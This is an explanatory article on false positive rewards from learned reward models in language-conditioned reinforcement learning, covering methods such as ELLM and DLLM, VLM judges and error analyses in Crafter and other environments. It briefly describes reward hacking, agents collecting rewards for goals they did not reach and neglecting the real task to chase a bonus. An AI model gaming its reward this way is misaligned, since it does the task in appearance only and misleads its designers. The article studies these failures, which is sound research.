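# False positive rewards from learned reward models in language-conditioned reinforcement learning

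## How can an agent be rewarded for reaching a goal stated in words?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot's workspace, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training makes the actions that brought high reward more likely. In language-conditioned reinforcement learning, the reward depends on a goal or instruction in words, such as "chop a tree", so training needs a way to check whether the agent did what the words describe. Often this is a reward model, a learned function that takes in the agent's behaviour and outputs the reward. Learned functions make mistakes, including false positive rewards (or spurious rewards), which are rewards the agent receives for goals it did not reach.

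### Agents, policies and rewards

At every step the agent gets an observation, such as a picture of the screen, and picks an action. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights. Tasks are usually split into episodes. An episode ends when the agent dies, finishes the task or runs out of time, and then a new attempt begins.

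The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the episode, except that later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, defines the return as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the start. After 17 steps it is worth 0.84, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and that is *all* it looks for. Nothing in the formula refers to what the designer wanted, so if the reward and the intention come apart, training follows the reward.

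The easiest reward to write down is a sparse one, which is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. But an agent that never happens to reach the goal has nothing to learn from. *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) gives the example of a simulated robot arm that should press a green button. Until the arm happens to press it, every attempt gets a reward of 0. A dense reward avoids this problem by rewarding partial progress, such as getting closer to the next waypoint. Agents learn faster from a dense reward, but someone has to design and tune it for each task.

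### Putting the goal into words

An agent with one fixed reward learns one task. To train an agent that does many tasks on request, researchers give the policy a second input, the goal g. They write the policy as π(a | o, g), the probability of action a given observation o and goal g. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) classifies instruction following as a language-conditional task because interpreting and carrying out the instruction is the task itself. A good instruction follower should also handle instructions it never saw in training.

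The reward function also needs the goal as an input. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, write it as R(o, a, o′ | g), where o is the observation before the action a, o′ is the observation after it, and g is the goal. Suppose o shows the agent beside a tree, a is the chopping action, and o′ shows one more piece of wood in the agent's inventory. Then R should be 1 if the goal is "chop a tree" and 0 if the goal is "drink water", even though the event is the same.

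A goal can also be specified as a target state. Du and colleagues favor language because people without technical training can use it to state goals, the goals can be more abstract than any particular state, and an agent that knows the parts of a phrase is more likely to handle a new combination of them.

### Who decides whether the agent succeeded?

Writing R(o, a, o′ | g) down is easy. Computing it can be very hard.

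Rewarding the agent is easier in a simulator because the program that runs the game tracks how much wood the agent carries. A programmer can compare the count before and after an action and reward the agent based on the change. Ground-truth reward is reward that comes from the simulator's true state in this way and arrives exactly when the agent reaches the goal.

A robot told to shut a kitchen drawer has a camera image, but no label showing whether the drawer is shut. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) report that robotics groups have either had people label the episodes by hand, which takes a lot of labour, or had engineers write reward functions, which take long trial and error and still break easily.

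Even with access to the true state, someone has to turn the words into a test. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere, in any orientation, with irrelevant blue blocks around it, and a program that checks for it has to contain an interpreter for the whole instruction language. In the paper's own small grid world, just 36 instructions about arrangements of blocks refer to 390 million correct goal states. Ordinary words can also be ambiguous. For example, a block in the top right corner may or may not count as "above" one in the bottom left. Bahdanau and colleagues decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that only a block in the cell immediately above counts.

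A learned reward model can compute the reward from a record of the agent's behaviour and the goal in words. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a simple example, a network that takes two images and a text description of the goal and returns a single number. Du and colleagues compare a text description of what the agent did with the goal. Others show a recording of the episode to a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images or video together with text, and have it grade the result. Lee and colleagues tested 22 VLMs as graders on 2,831 robot episodes and reported in January 2026 that none excelled across tasks.

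*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of error a reward model can make. A reward is a false positive if it is above zero for a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) that does not satisfy the instruction, and a false negative if it is about zero for a trajectory that does.

A parent promises a child a sticker for brushing their teeth, but judges from the next room by the sound of running water. If the child runs the tap without brushing, they still get the sticker, which is a false positive. Brushing with the tap off earns nothing, which is a false negative. The sound is decent evidence most mornings, until the child works out that running the tap is enough to get a sticker. Running it just for the sticker is an everyday form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designer intended.

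A reward model can avoid all false positives by never giving a reward, or all false negatives by always giving one, so neither error rate means much without the other. Discounting can also make a false positive worth more than a genuine reward that comes later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a mistaken reward of 1 after 5 steps is worth 0.95 at the start, while a genuine reward of 1 after 15 steps is worth 0.86. An agent that can collect only one of them gets a higher return from the mistaken reward.

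### Crafter

The game Crafter recurs in research on learned language rewards. Du and colleagues trained agents in it, as did Huang and colleagues. Hafner (2021) built it as a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft and described it in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. The world is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with forests, lakes, mountains and caves, and every episode has a new map. The agent sees a small colour image of the nine by seven cells around it, with its inventory and health underneath. It has 17 actions and must eat, drink, sleep and avoid zombies. The episode ends when its health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

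Crafter has 22 achievements, many of which depend on others. The agent can chop a tree for wood, use the wood to make a table, and stand next to the table to make a pickaxe from more wood. With this pickaxe it can mine stone, which it needs to make a furnace. When a table and a furnace are nearby, the agent can combine wood, coal and iron into an iron pickaxe, which it needs for the last achievement, collecting a diamond. Crafter's own reward is +1 the first time the agent unlocks an achievement in an episode, +0.1 for each health point it regains, and -0.1 for each health point it loses.

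Crafter also records exact inventory counts, achievement counts, the agent's coordinates and a labelled map, none of which the agent is allowed to see. These records are useful for studying false positives because an experimenter can train an agent on a learned reward, withhold the true one, and afterwards check each reward the agent received against what happened.

### Pretraining and exploration bonuses

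Often the final task isn't known when training starts, or its reward is so sparse that an untrained agent would never find it. Pretraining is meant to help in these cases. The agent first spends a long time in the environment without any task reward, learning skills that may be useful later. Researchers then either test it directly on the final task or train it further on that task.

During pretraining, the agent still needs some reward. The traditional choice is an exploration bonus, which rewards reaching new or surprising situations regardless of the task. One widely used version, random network distillation (RND), trains a network to predict the output of a second, fixed network for each image. The prediction error serves as the bonus because it is larger for unfamiliar images.

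Hafner's 2021 tests measured how well this works in Crafter. The table gives the share of episodes in which a player unlocked an achievement at least once. The programs had a limit of one million steps. DreamerV2, a learning algorithm, trained on Crafter's own reward. The human players were experienced and recorded 100 games.

| Achievement | Random actions | RND bonus only | DreamerV2, true reward | Human experts |
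|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Place table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 59.6% | 100% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Collect iron | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53% |
| Collect diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12% |

The bonus roughly quadrupled the rate of table-making compared with random play, but it stopped helping a few branches up the tree. The RND agent also planted saplings less often than random play, in 21.4% of episodes compared with 44.6%. A novelty bonus rewards whatever is new, whether or not it is worth doing. Du and colleagues mention the standard example of a television that shows static. The picture is always new, so the agent keeps earning the bonus for watching but learns nothing.

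Their remedy was to let a large language model suggest sensible goals for the agent's current situation and to reward the agent for reaching them. By their account this kind of pretraining should pay off when the substitute reward is easier to earn than the task reward and also well aligned with it. False positives threaten the second condition, and in pretraining there is no task reward alongside to set the agent right. (Du and colleagues also altered the game. They replaced its all-purpose "do" action with specific verb and noun pairs, "eat zombie" among them, made the agent stronger against enemies, and cut the wood needed for a table from two pieces to one. Their scores are therefore not comparable with those in the table.)

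### Where learned language rewards came from

Earlier attempts to learn rewards for instructions had relied on a formal language for specifying the reward. Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) believed that their work and a concurrent project, *From Language to Goals* (2019), were the first to learn such rewards directly from pixels. Their reward model estimates the probability that a state satisfies an instruction, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the estimate exceeds 0.5. The positive training examples came from a fixed collection of instructions with matching goal states, and the negative examples were states the agent had just reached. As the agent improves, more of these supposed negatives are actually successes, so the researchers discarded the highest-scoring ones and got their best results when they kept only the lowest 25%. On 990 instructions about the positions of blocks,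 the agent reached 99.5% success, compared with 99.9% for an agent that had the ground-truth reward and an extra training objective. The reward model's false negative rate stayed under 3% throughout training, but its false positive rate was 20 to 50% during the first 20 million steps. The researchers suspected that these early false positives helped by giving the untrained agent something to learn from. It probably also helped that the reward model kept training on the agent's latest states, because a state that had wrongly earned a reward could then become a negative example.

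In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) used language only to add hints to the environment's reward. Their agent played parts of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and received a true +1 for reaching the goal. A learned model compared an instruction such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left" with how often the agent had used each action so far, and produced a score φ between −1 and 1. The hint at each step was γφₜ − φₜ₋₁, roughly the change in the score. With discounting, the hints over T steps add up to γᵀφ_T − φ₀, so the agent later loses whatever it gains when a score wrongly rises, and the hints don't change which policy is best. Over 15 tasks, agents with hints completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 for agents without them. On one task the hints slowed learning, which the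 researchers traced to the model having interpreted the word "jump" poorly. In their 2020 paper, Goyal and colleagues replaced the action counts with video of a robot arm from three viewpoints. Adding the new scores to a hand-designed dense reward raised the mean number of successful episodes from 79.4 to 126.9. To guard against false positives in scenes with several objects, the negative examples paired the video with a description of an object that was on the table but that the arm had left alone, so the model could not score a match just because the object was in view. Both papers tested short tasks and kept the environment's reward in place. When Huang and colleagues tried to scale the Montezuma's Revenge result up to the full game, the agent struggled. Reward shaping is still used. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its hints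 from a VLM's preferences between pairs of images, and describes rewards based on the similarity of image and goal embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the picture and the text) as very noisy.

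## How is a reward computed from a generated description?

ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), a method from Du and colleagues, turns what the agent just did into a short text, compares that text with the goal, and rewards the agent if the two are similar enough. Because both are text, an ordinary pretrained language model can compare them, but the reward then depends on how well the short text captures what the agent did.

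### One step of ELLM

Suppose the agent in Crafter stands in front of a tree, with a cow nearby. A state captioner describes the situation in text, such as "You see tree, grass, and cow. You are targeting tree." It also lists what the agent carries and whether it is hungry or hurt. ELLM puts this text into a prompt with the verbs the agent can use, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?" A large language model (OpenAI's Codex in the Crafter experiments) then outputs a list of goals, such as "chop tree" and "attack cow".

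The agent then picks one of 260 actions, many of them nonsense like "drink skeleton". Its policy gets the image and an embedding of the state caption. Two variants use the same reward but differ in whether the policy also gets an embedding of the suggested goals. Without that embedding, the policy has to infer from the situation what is likely to be rewarded.

After the action, a transition captioner describes what changed between o and o′. Call this caption c. A pretrained model called SentenceBERT converts the caption and each goal g into embeddings E(c) and E(g), and ELLM computes their cosine similarity:

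Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, so only their direction affects the score. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0. Two identical phrases always score 1. Real sentence embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

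The reward for a single goal is

R(o, a, o′ | g) = Δ(c, g) if Δ(c, g) > T, and 0 otherwise,

where T is the similarity threshold. Above the threshold the agent receives the score itself, so a close match pays more than a loose one. With k suggested goals, ELLM takes the best match:

Δmax = max(Δ(c, g₁), …, Δ(c, gₖ))

The agent receives a reward of Δmax if Δmax exceeds T, and zero otherwise. It gets at most one reward per step, however many goals the caption resembles. Adding a goal to the list can raise Δmax but never lower it, so a longer list gives a caption more chances to match a goal by accident.

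Before comparing anything, ELLM drops every goal that the agent has already achieved in the current episode, so only the first tree it chops earns a reward. When Du and colleagues removed this filter, the agent just repeated a small set of easy goals. But during pretraining the filter also discourages useful repetition, such as chopping four trees in a row, which was one of their later test tasks.

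At the end of the step, ELLM stores the observations, action, goals and reward in a buffer, from which a standard learning algorithm updates the policy. The next step begins with a new prompt. At 0.02 seconds per query, the queries for a run of five million steps would take about 27 hours, so the researchers saved the language model's answers and reused them whenever the same description came up.

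The suggested goals can also be bad. About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable in the situation. Others included "mine grass" and "attack plant", and 32.4% of the goals the agent was rewarded for defied common sense. If the goal is "attack plant" and the agent attacks a plant, the reward is correct even though the goal is pointless. Such a reward isn't a false positive, and a better captioner would not prevent it.

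Du and colleagues used Housekeep, a simulated home, as their second environment. There they asked the language model a yes-or-no question about each pairing of an object with a place to put it, instead of letting the model write goals freely. They accepted the goal if "Yes" was more probable than "No". This test accepted putting a vase on the living-room table, but the environment's answer key counts that placement as wrong. An agent that puts the vase there reaches its stated goal but gets no credit on the real task.

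### Two ways to write the caption

The hard-coded captioners take their information from the simulator. For the state caption, a program looks up the label of every visible cell, lists each kind of object once without counting, and fills in a template. If the hunger score is below 9, it adds that the agent is hungry. The caption omits anything the template has no words for, such as whether two saplings stand side by side.

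The hard-coded transition captioner is even simpler, because every action in the modified Crafter already has a name made of a verb and a noun. If the agent takes the action "eat cow", the caption is "eat cow".

This is very close to ground-truth reward, but not identical. Du and colleagues counted an action as a success when the agent tried it in front of the right object. An agent that takes the action "mine stone" while facing stone, but without a pickaxe, can therefore earn the reward without getting any stone. Of the rewarded goals, 1.1% didn't fit the situation. So the "perfect" captioner that they compared with the learned one also produced a few false positives.

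A robot can't look things up in a simulator. To test ELLM without such lookups, the researchers replaced the transition captioner with a learned model, a slightly modified version of ClipCap. ClipCap enables a text-only language model to caption pictures by translating a picture's embedding into a few vectors that take the place of the caption's first words. The language model then continues from there.

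In ELLM's version, an image model called CLIP embeds the frame before the action and the frame after it. The captioner joins these two embeddings to a record of what changed in the agent's inventory and in the set of objects in view. A small network maps the combined input to 10 tokens (the units in which a language model takes in text), and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, writes the caption from that prefix. Training updates only the small network's weights, while those of CLIP and GPT-2 stay frozen.

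The captioner needs little training data. Its training set had 847 captions written by people and 900 synthetic ones drawn from lists of three to eight phrasings for each type of transition. The transitions came from an agent that could already play, but at the start of pretraining the captioner has to describe a novice agent, whose behavior probably looks rather different.

Unlike the simulator's captions, those written by people were sentences such as "You built a sword out of wood" and "You just stared at the sea", while the goals were still phrases of two or three words. A sentence and a phrase about the same event tend to score lower than two identical phrases, so with a strict threshold the agent would get no reward for much of what it achieved. Du and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold to 0.5.

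The setup with the learned captioner still relied on simulator information that an agent with only a camera would not have. The state captioner was still hard-coded, and part of the learned captioner's input, the inventory and the list of visible objects, came from the game's internal state. During pretraining, the researchers also ran the learned captioner only on transitions where an action had succeeded, so a failed swing at a tree could not produce a false positive.

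### The same event through both captioners

Suppose the agent chops a tree while its list of goals contains "chop tree", "chop grass" and "attack cow". The learned captioner's sentence, the hard-coded captioner's threshold of 0.9 and the scores below are invented, except for the score of 1 for identical phrases. The learned captioner's threshold of 0.5 is its actual value.

| Goal | Hard-coded caption: "chop tree" | Learned caption: "You cut down a tree for its wood" |
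|---|---|---|
| chop tree | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| chop grass | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| attack cow | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The best match is correct with either captioner. The agent earns a reward of 1.00 with the hard-coded caption and 0.74 with the learned one. The learned caption also clears the threshold for "chop grass", but this doesn't affect the reward because only the highest match counts.

Now the agent chops a second tree. The filter has already removed "chop tree" from the list. With the hard-coded caption, the best remaining score is 0.68, below the threshold of 0.9, so the agent gets no reward. With the learned caption, the best remaining score is 0.56, above the threshold of 0.5, so the agent gets a reward of 0.56 for "chop grass" although it chopped a tree. If the filter removes each goal once it has been rewarded, "chop grass" is now gone too, and the agent will get no reward when it does chop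 grass.

Raising the threshold to 0.6 would remove this false positive. But if the captioner had described the first tree as "You got some wood", with a score of 0.52 for "chop tree", the higher threshold would have withheld a reward that the agent deserved. These numbers are made up, but Du and colleagues did find that their reward often confused goals that share a word.

### DLLM: paying for imagined events

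In ELLM, the agent has to act in the game to find out the reward for a transition. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2024) introduced DLLM (Dreaming with Large Language Models), which makes the comparison inside a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next. An agent with a world model can practise on imagined sequences, so it needs less time in the real game.

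While the agent plays for real, a transition captioner describes each step and SentenceBERT embeds the description. The world model learns to predict that embedding along with the next image and the game's reward. For practice, it then imagines 15 steps ahead from a stored situation. Nobody captions the imagined steps. DLLM takes the predicted caption embedding and computes its cosine similarity with each of the K goals that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had suggested (five at a time in Crafter). Scores of 0.5 or less become 0. The bonus at imagined step t is

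rₜ = α Σₖ wₖ,ₜ · iₖ

where wₖ,ₜ is the score for goal k, iₖ is a weight for how novel the goal is, and α sets the overall size of the bonus. Each goal counts only at the first step where its score passes the threshold.

The novelty weight comes from random network distillation, applied to the embedding of the goal instead of to an image. As a goal recurs, the prediction error shrinks, and so does the reward for reaching that goal. Liu and colleagues subtract the error's running average, so the formula, taken literally, makes the weight negative once the error falls below that average. The weight reflects novelty over the whole of training, whereas ELLM's filter resets every episode.

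DLLM also sums the rewards for matching goals, whereas ELLM takes the maximum. In the invented example, the first chopped tree would earn a reward for "chop tree" and an additional one for "chop grass", so the wrong match would raise the reward immediately, whereas taking the maximum would hide it. The world model is a second source of error. If it wrongly predicts the embedding of "collect iron" for an imagined step, the agent earns a reward in imagination for an event that would not have happened.

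DLLM adds the bonus to the game's own reward instead of replacing it, which gives some protection, but the balance between the two is delicate. In Crafter, the method worked well when the bonus's weight, α, was 1, but Liu and colleagues describe the results at α = 2 as catastrophic. They attribute this to the agent pursuing the bonus and neglecting the game.

DLLM trains new captioners using ELLM's method, but with a prefix of 32 tokens instead of 10. The largest change is that Liu and colleagues altered the simulators to label the training data with captions in a fixed format, such as "attack the zombie". They also asked the language model for goals in a similar style. This avoids much of the mismatch between conversational captions and terse goals, but gives up the variety of human language that Du and colleagues wanted to test. Labels from a program take little effort to produce, so the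 training sets could be larger for more complex games, from about 1,000 examples in Crafter to 100,000 in Minecraft.

More labels can't help a captioner distinguish actions that look the same on screen. In HomeGrid, a simulated house that is one of their environments, a robot can open a bin by using the pedal, lifting the lid or grasping it, but the screen originally didn't show which it had done. The researchers had to add an icon for each action before a captioner could describe them.

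### Designs that drop the caption or the cosine

A reward model can work without generating a caption, and it can use a comparison other than cosine similarity. The table compares ELLM with three alternatives.

| Design | What goes into the comparison | What decides whether the goal matches | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | Caption and goal | Cosine similarity above a threshold | The similarity score, once per goal and episode |
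| Direct embedding comparison | Image or video, and goal | Cosine similarity, usually with a threshold | The similarity score, often many times over |
| Generative VLM | Images, actions and goal | A verdict the model writes | 1 or 0, or a grade for each step |
| Caption, then reason | Caption, actions and goal | A verdict a language model writes | 1 or 0, or a grade for each step |

Besides feeding a captioner, CLIP can be used to compute a reward without a caption. OpenAI trained it on pairs of pictures and texts so that a picture and its description get similar embeddings. It is an encoder VLM, meaning that it outputs embeddings and no text. A reward model can use the cosine similarity between the embedding of what the agent did and the embedding of the instruction. Huang and colleagues trace this approach back to well before CLIP, when researchers trained image and text encoders from scratch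 and mostly tested them on short tasks.

Comparing a picture directly with a sentence removes the captioner, along with the work of collecting captions and the trouble with phrasing, but it also removes the only part a person can read. When ELLM rewards the wrong thing, someone can read the caption and tell whether the captioner misdescribed the event or the comparison went wrong afterwards. No one can tell what went wrong from a similarity of 0.6 between a picture and a sentence.

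Huang and colleagues built two reward models of this kind. One follows Goyal and colleagues' PixL2R but looks only at the current frame. This is enough to recognize "reach the ladder" but not "climb down the ladder", because a still picture of a figure on a ladder could show it climbing up or down. The other, called ELLM-, compares the instruction with the changes along the agent's trajectory. Despite its name, it leaves out the language model's suggestions. An expert writes a walkthrough in advance, and a pointer moves through it so that only one instruction counts at a time. The reward therefore involves no maximum over k goals, and a wrong match can only come from the current instruction.

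Earlier reward models of this type reportedly kept giving reward while the score stayed above the threshold, until the total reached a cap. An agent that triggers a false positive by chance can therefore stand still and keep getting rewarded, whereas ELLM would reward it only once.

**Asking a generative VLM.** A generative VLM outputs text, so one can show it the result and ask whether the agent succeeded. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for agents that operate websites and phones. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, received the user's instruction, the list of actions and the final screenshot. It wrote out its reasoning and then a verdict. The reward, given at the end of the attempt, was 1 if the verdict was success and 0 if it was failure. In another version, the model graded every step, giving 1 for finishing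 the task, a smaller value for progress and a negative value for a useless action.

This method needs no similarity threshold, and the model can consider the meaning of the whole instruction. The drawback is that grading every step requires a query to a large model. Pan and colleagues used the verdicts to decide when an agent should try again and which of its recorded actions were good enough to imitate, but not for reinforcement learning.

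**Captioning, then reasoning over the text.** Their other design is closer to ELLM, but replaces the cosine similarity with written reasoning. A VLM describes the screenshot. A language model that never sees the screenshot then reads the description, the actions and the instruction, and writes a verdict. For the captioner, they fine-tuned an open model, Qwen-VL-chat, on 1,263 screenshots with descriptions that GPT-4V drafted and people checked. They also gave it the output of a text-recognition program to keep it from inventing what was on the screen.

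The captioner was deliberately not shown the instruction. When it had the instruction, it was more likely to describe things that would have mattered for the task but weren't on the page. Such a captioner would produce false positives because it would tend to report whatever the agent was supposed to achieve. ELLM's captioners don't receive the goal either.

Pan and colleagues compared the verdicts with handwritten tests on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, and with human judgments on 120 Android phone tasks. The table gives the share of verdicts that agreed.

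| Judge | Websites (WebArena) | Android phones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-chat alone | 68.0% | 70.2% |
| Captioner, then Mixtral | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4V alone | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Captioner, then GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |

The open VLM did worst when it judged alone. It did better when it wrote captions and Mixtral, an open language model, did the reasoning, although the fine-tuning and text recognition must account for some of that gain. GPT-4V, a much stronger model, gained little or nothing from separating captioning from reasoning.

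The WebArena agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because the agent completed only 15.6% of its tasks when the researchers reran it. A judge that always answered "failed" would have agreed with the tests on about 84% of the tasks, more than any of the four judges did, but would have been useless as a reward. Agreement also counts false positives and false negatives equally, although they have very different effects on an agent that learns from the verdicts.

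Pan and colleagues reviewed 30 wrong WebArena verdicts from each system by hand to find the causes. In the systems with a captioner, about 10% of the errors came from captions that had lost crucial information. Faulty reasoning caused about 50% of the errors with GPT-4 or GPT-4V and about 70% with Mixtral. Most of the rest came from instructions that left it unclear what would count as success. Pan and colleagues also checked 20 correct verdicts from each system and found faulty reasoning in roughly one in ten.

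## Why does the reward pay for goals that were not reached, and how often?

A reward that depends on comparing a caption with a goal can be wrong because of an error in either the caption or the comparison. If the agent drinks from a lake and the captioner writes "You collected some wood", the comparison correctly matches this caption to the goal "collect wood", and the agent gets a reward for drinking. The comparison itself is wrong when an accurate caption about chopping a tree also clears the threshold for "chop grass".

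These errors need different fixes. More training data may help a captioner distinguish water from wood, but even a perfect captioner would not stop the comparison from scoring "chop tree" and "chop grass" as similar. A researcher can separate the two sources by writing correct captions by hand and running the comparison on them, so that any remaining false positives come from the comparison. Captions caused only about 10% of the wrong verdicts that Pan and colleagues reviewed, but their systems used written reasoning, so the split may be different for cosine similarity.

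### ELLM's reward confusion matrix

Du and colleagues measured both sources together in a reward confusion matrix for Crafter. Each row is something the agent achieved, and each column is a goal the reward model might detect. Each cell gives the probability that the learned caption for the row's achievement matches the column's goal at a threshold of 0.5. A perfect reward model would have 100% on the diagonal and 0% everywhere else. The false negative rate for a goal is 100% minus its diagonal value, and the off-diagonal values are false positive rates. The rows don't have to add up to 100%, because one caption can match several goals or none.

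The researchers filled in the matrix using recordings of an expert agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each row is based on 27 to 100 examples, with the fewest for "mine iron", the rarest achievement.

The false negative rate averaged 11%, so the reward model detected most of what the expert achieved. But the rate for "chop grass" was 100%, because annotators had captioned the training data with the outcome of chopping grass, which is collecting a sapling, rather than the action. A caption like "You collected a sapling from the ground" is accurate, but it isn't similar enough to "chop grass" to earn a reward. This one goal also inflates the average. In a matrix with 20 rows, for example, a single row at 100% adds five percentage points.

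False positives were the bigger problem. Du and colleagues call the false positive rate "rather high" and report that these errors often occurred between achievements that share a word, such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". When the expert chopped a tree, the caption very probably matched "chop grass" as well as "chop tree".

Every match for "chop grass" in this test was false. The reward model never detected the expert chopping grass, but it often reported a match when the expert chopped a tree. This failure is not apparent from the average false negative rate of 11%.

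Because ELLM gives a reward only for the best match on the agent's current list of goals, false rewards are rarer than one would expect from the matrix. How much rarer depends on which goals the language model suggests and what the agent has already done.

The pattern of shared words suggests that the comparison is the main cause, but doesn't prove it. A wood pickaxe and a stone pickaxe have similar names and probably also look similar in a small picture. If the captioner mixed them up, the matrix would show the same pattern.

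The matrix has other limits. A false match that never occurs in 27 examples could still have a true rate as high as about 10% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), or about 3% with 100 examples. The test was also probably easier than captioning a beginner, because the expert was the same kind of agent that had supplied the captioner's training data. Finally, no row covers steps on which the agent achieved nothing, such as walking across a field or swinging at a tree from too far away. ELLM did not need such a row because it ran the learned captioner only on successful actions, but a reward model that scores every step would face mostly these cases.

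### DLLM's matrix for HomeGrid

Liu and colleagues made the same kind of matrix for DLLM's captioner in HomeGrid, the simulated house, with achievements such as "go to the dining room" as the rows. They describe the captioner's accuracy as strong, even on situations outside its training data, but don't give an average error rate to compare with ELLM's 11%.

The result should be better than in Crafter, partly because DLLM's fixed templates allow a correct caption to match its goal word for word. This should prevent misses like the one with the sapling.

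The captioner was also trained on more examples, about 10,000 compared with 1,747 for ELLM's. Liu and colleagues took one example from every thousand steps of another agent's 10-million-step training run, so the examples probably include clumsy early play as well as skilled play. The researchers also measured the matrix during real interaction with the environment.

However, fixed templates don't prevent false matches between different goals. "Go to the kitchen" and "go to the dining room" still share most of their words, and DLLM's threshold is also 0.5. Liu and colleagues note that one achievement can trigger several rewards in their matrix too. The damage is limited in HomeGrid because the agent has only two goals at a time, one room to visit and one thing to do. If it enters the wrong room, the caption can match only one room goal by mistake.

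The two matrices come from different games, captions and amounts of training data, so comparing them can't show which change helped most. The HomeGrid matrix also covers only captions of real steps, so it leaves out the world model's mistakes about imagined steps.

### Why different outcomes get similar scores

A crude embedding that represents each text as a list of word counts shows how shared words produce false matches. With the vocabulary "chop", "tree" and "grass", the phrase "chop tree" becomes (1, 1, 0) and "chop grass" becomes (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs. The examples with pills, tools and machinery come from Huang and colleagues, but the scores are only illustrations.

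| First text | Second text | Word-count similarity |
|---|---|---|
| collect sapling | chop grass | 0.00 |
| chop tree | chop grass | 0.50 |
| make wood pickaxe | make stone pickaxe | 0.67 |
| take the red pill | take the blue pill | 0.75 |
| chop the tree | do not chop the tree | 0.77 |
| pick up a tool | pick up a tool, then fix a machine | 0.79 |
| turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance | perform maintenance, then turn off the machinery | 1.00 |

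The first pair scores zero, although both texts can describe the same event. Every other pair scores at least 0.5, even though the two texts mean different things. SentenceBERT is much better than a word counter because it encodes the whole phrase, and its scores would differ from these. But the errors in ELLM's matrix show a similar pattern, with captions matching the wrong goal when words overlapped and missing the right goal when they didn't.

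Huang and colleagues call this problem state entanglement. The similarity score depends more on the wording of an instruction than on the change required to carry it out. For example, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ in one word but lead to very different states.

This also affects reward models that compare images or video directly with an instruction. Suppose the embeddings of the two pill instructions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, which is an angle of about 18 degrees. A video of the agent taking the red pill scores 0.90 with the correct instruction, an angle of about 26 degrees. The angle between the video and the wrong instruction can't be more than the sum of these, 44 degrees, so the wrong instruction scores at least 0.72. These numbers are invented, but with any embeddings, a video close to one of two similar instructions is also fairly close to the other. A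 threshold can separate the two instructions only if it falls in the narrow gap between their scores.

### Missing steps and wrong order

Huang and colleagues' second problem, composition insensitivity, concerns instructions with several steps. If the instruction is "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", a score based on overall likeness can reward an agent that has only picked up the tool. It can also reward doing the steps in the wrong order, which is dangerous if the safety instruction is to turn off machinery before performing maintenance.

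An embedding compresses a whole video or sentence into one list of numbers, which can easily lose information about order. Training may do little to preserve that information. Huang and colleagues adapted their models to each game by contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of matching videos and texts together and pushes those of other pairs apart. If the other pairs mostly involve different objects, such as a video of a tree and a sentence about water, a model can tell them apart by recognizing the objects, without learning whether the agent finished the task or in what order it did things.

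To test for both problems, the researchers took trajectories paired with the instructions they fulfil and altered either the trajectory or the instruction. They did this in Crafter, Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid, a grid of rooms where the agent must touch objects in a given order. In the table, trajectory τ₁ fulfils instruction l₁, and τ₂ fulfils l₂.

| Test | Trajectory | Instruction | Is the instruction fulfilled? |
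|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed trajectory | τ₁ with its frames played backwards | l₁ | Usually not |
| Negated instruction | τ₁ | "do not" + l₁, or "avoid" + l₁ | No |
| Swapped order | τ₂, then τ₁ | l₁, then l₂ | Not if the order matters |
| Truncated trajectory | τ₁ only | l₁, then l₂ | No |
| Truncated instruction | τ₁, then τ₂ | l₁ only | Arguably yes |

Another test changed the order of the instructions instead of the trajectories. For comparison, the models also scored the original pairs and pairs that didn't match at all. A reliable reward model should give the altered pairs low scores, but the models gave them high scores in all three games.

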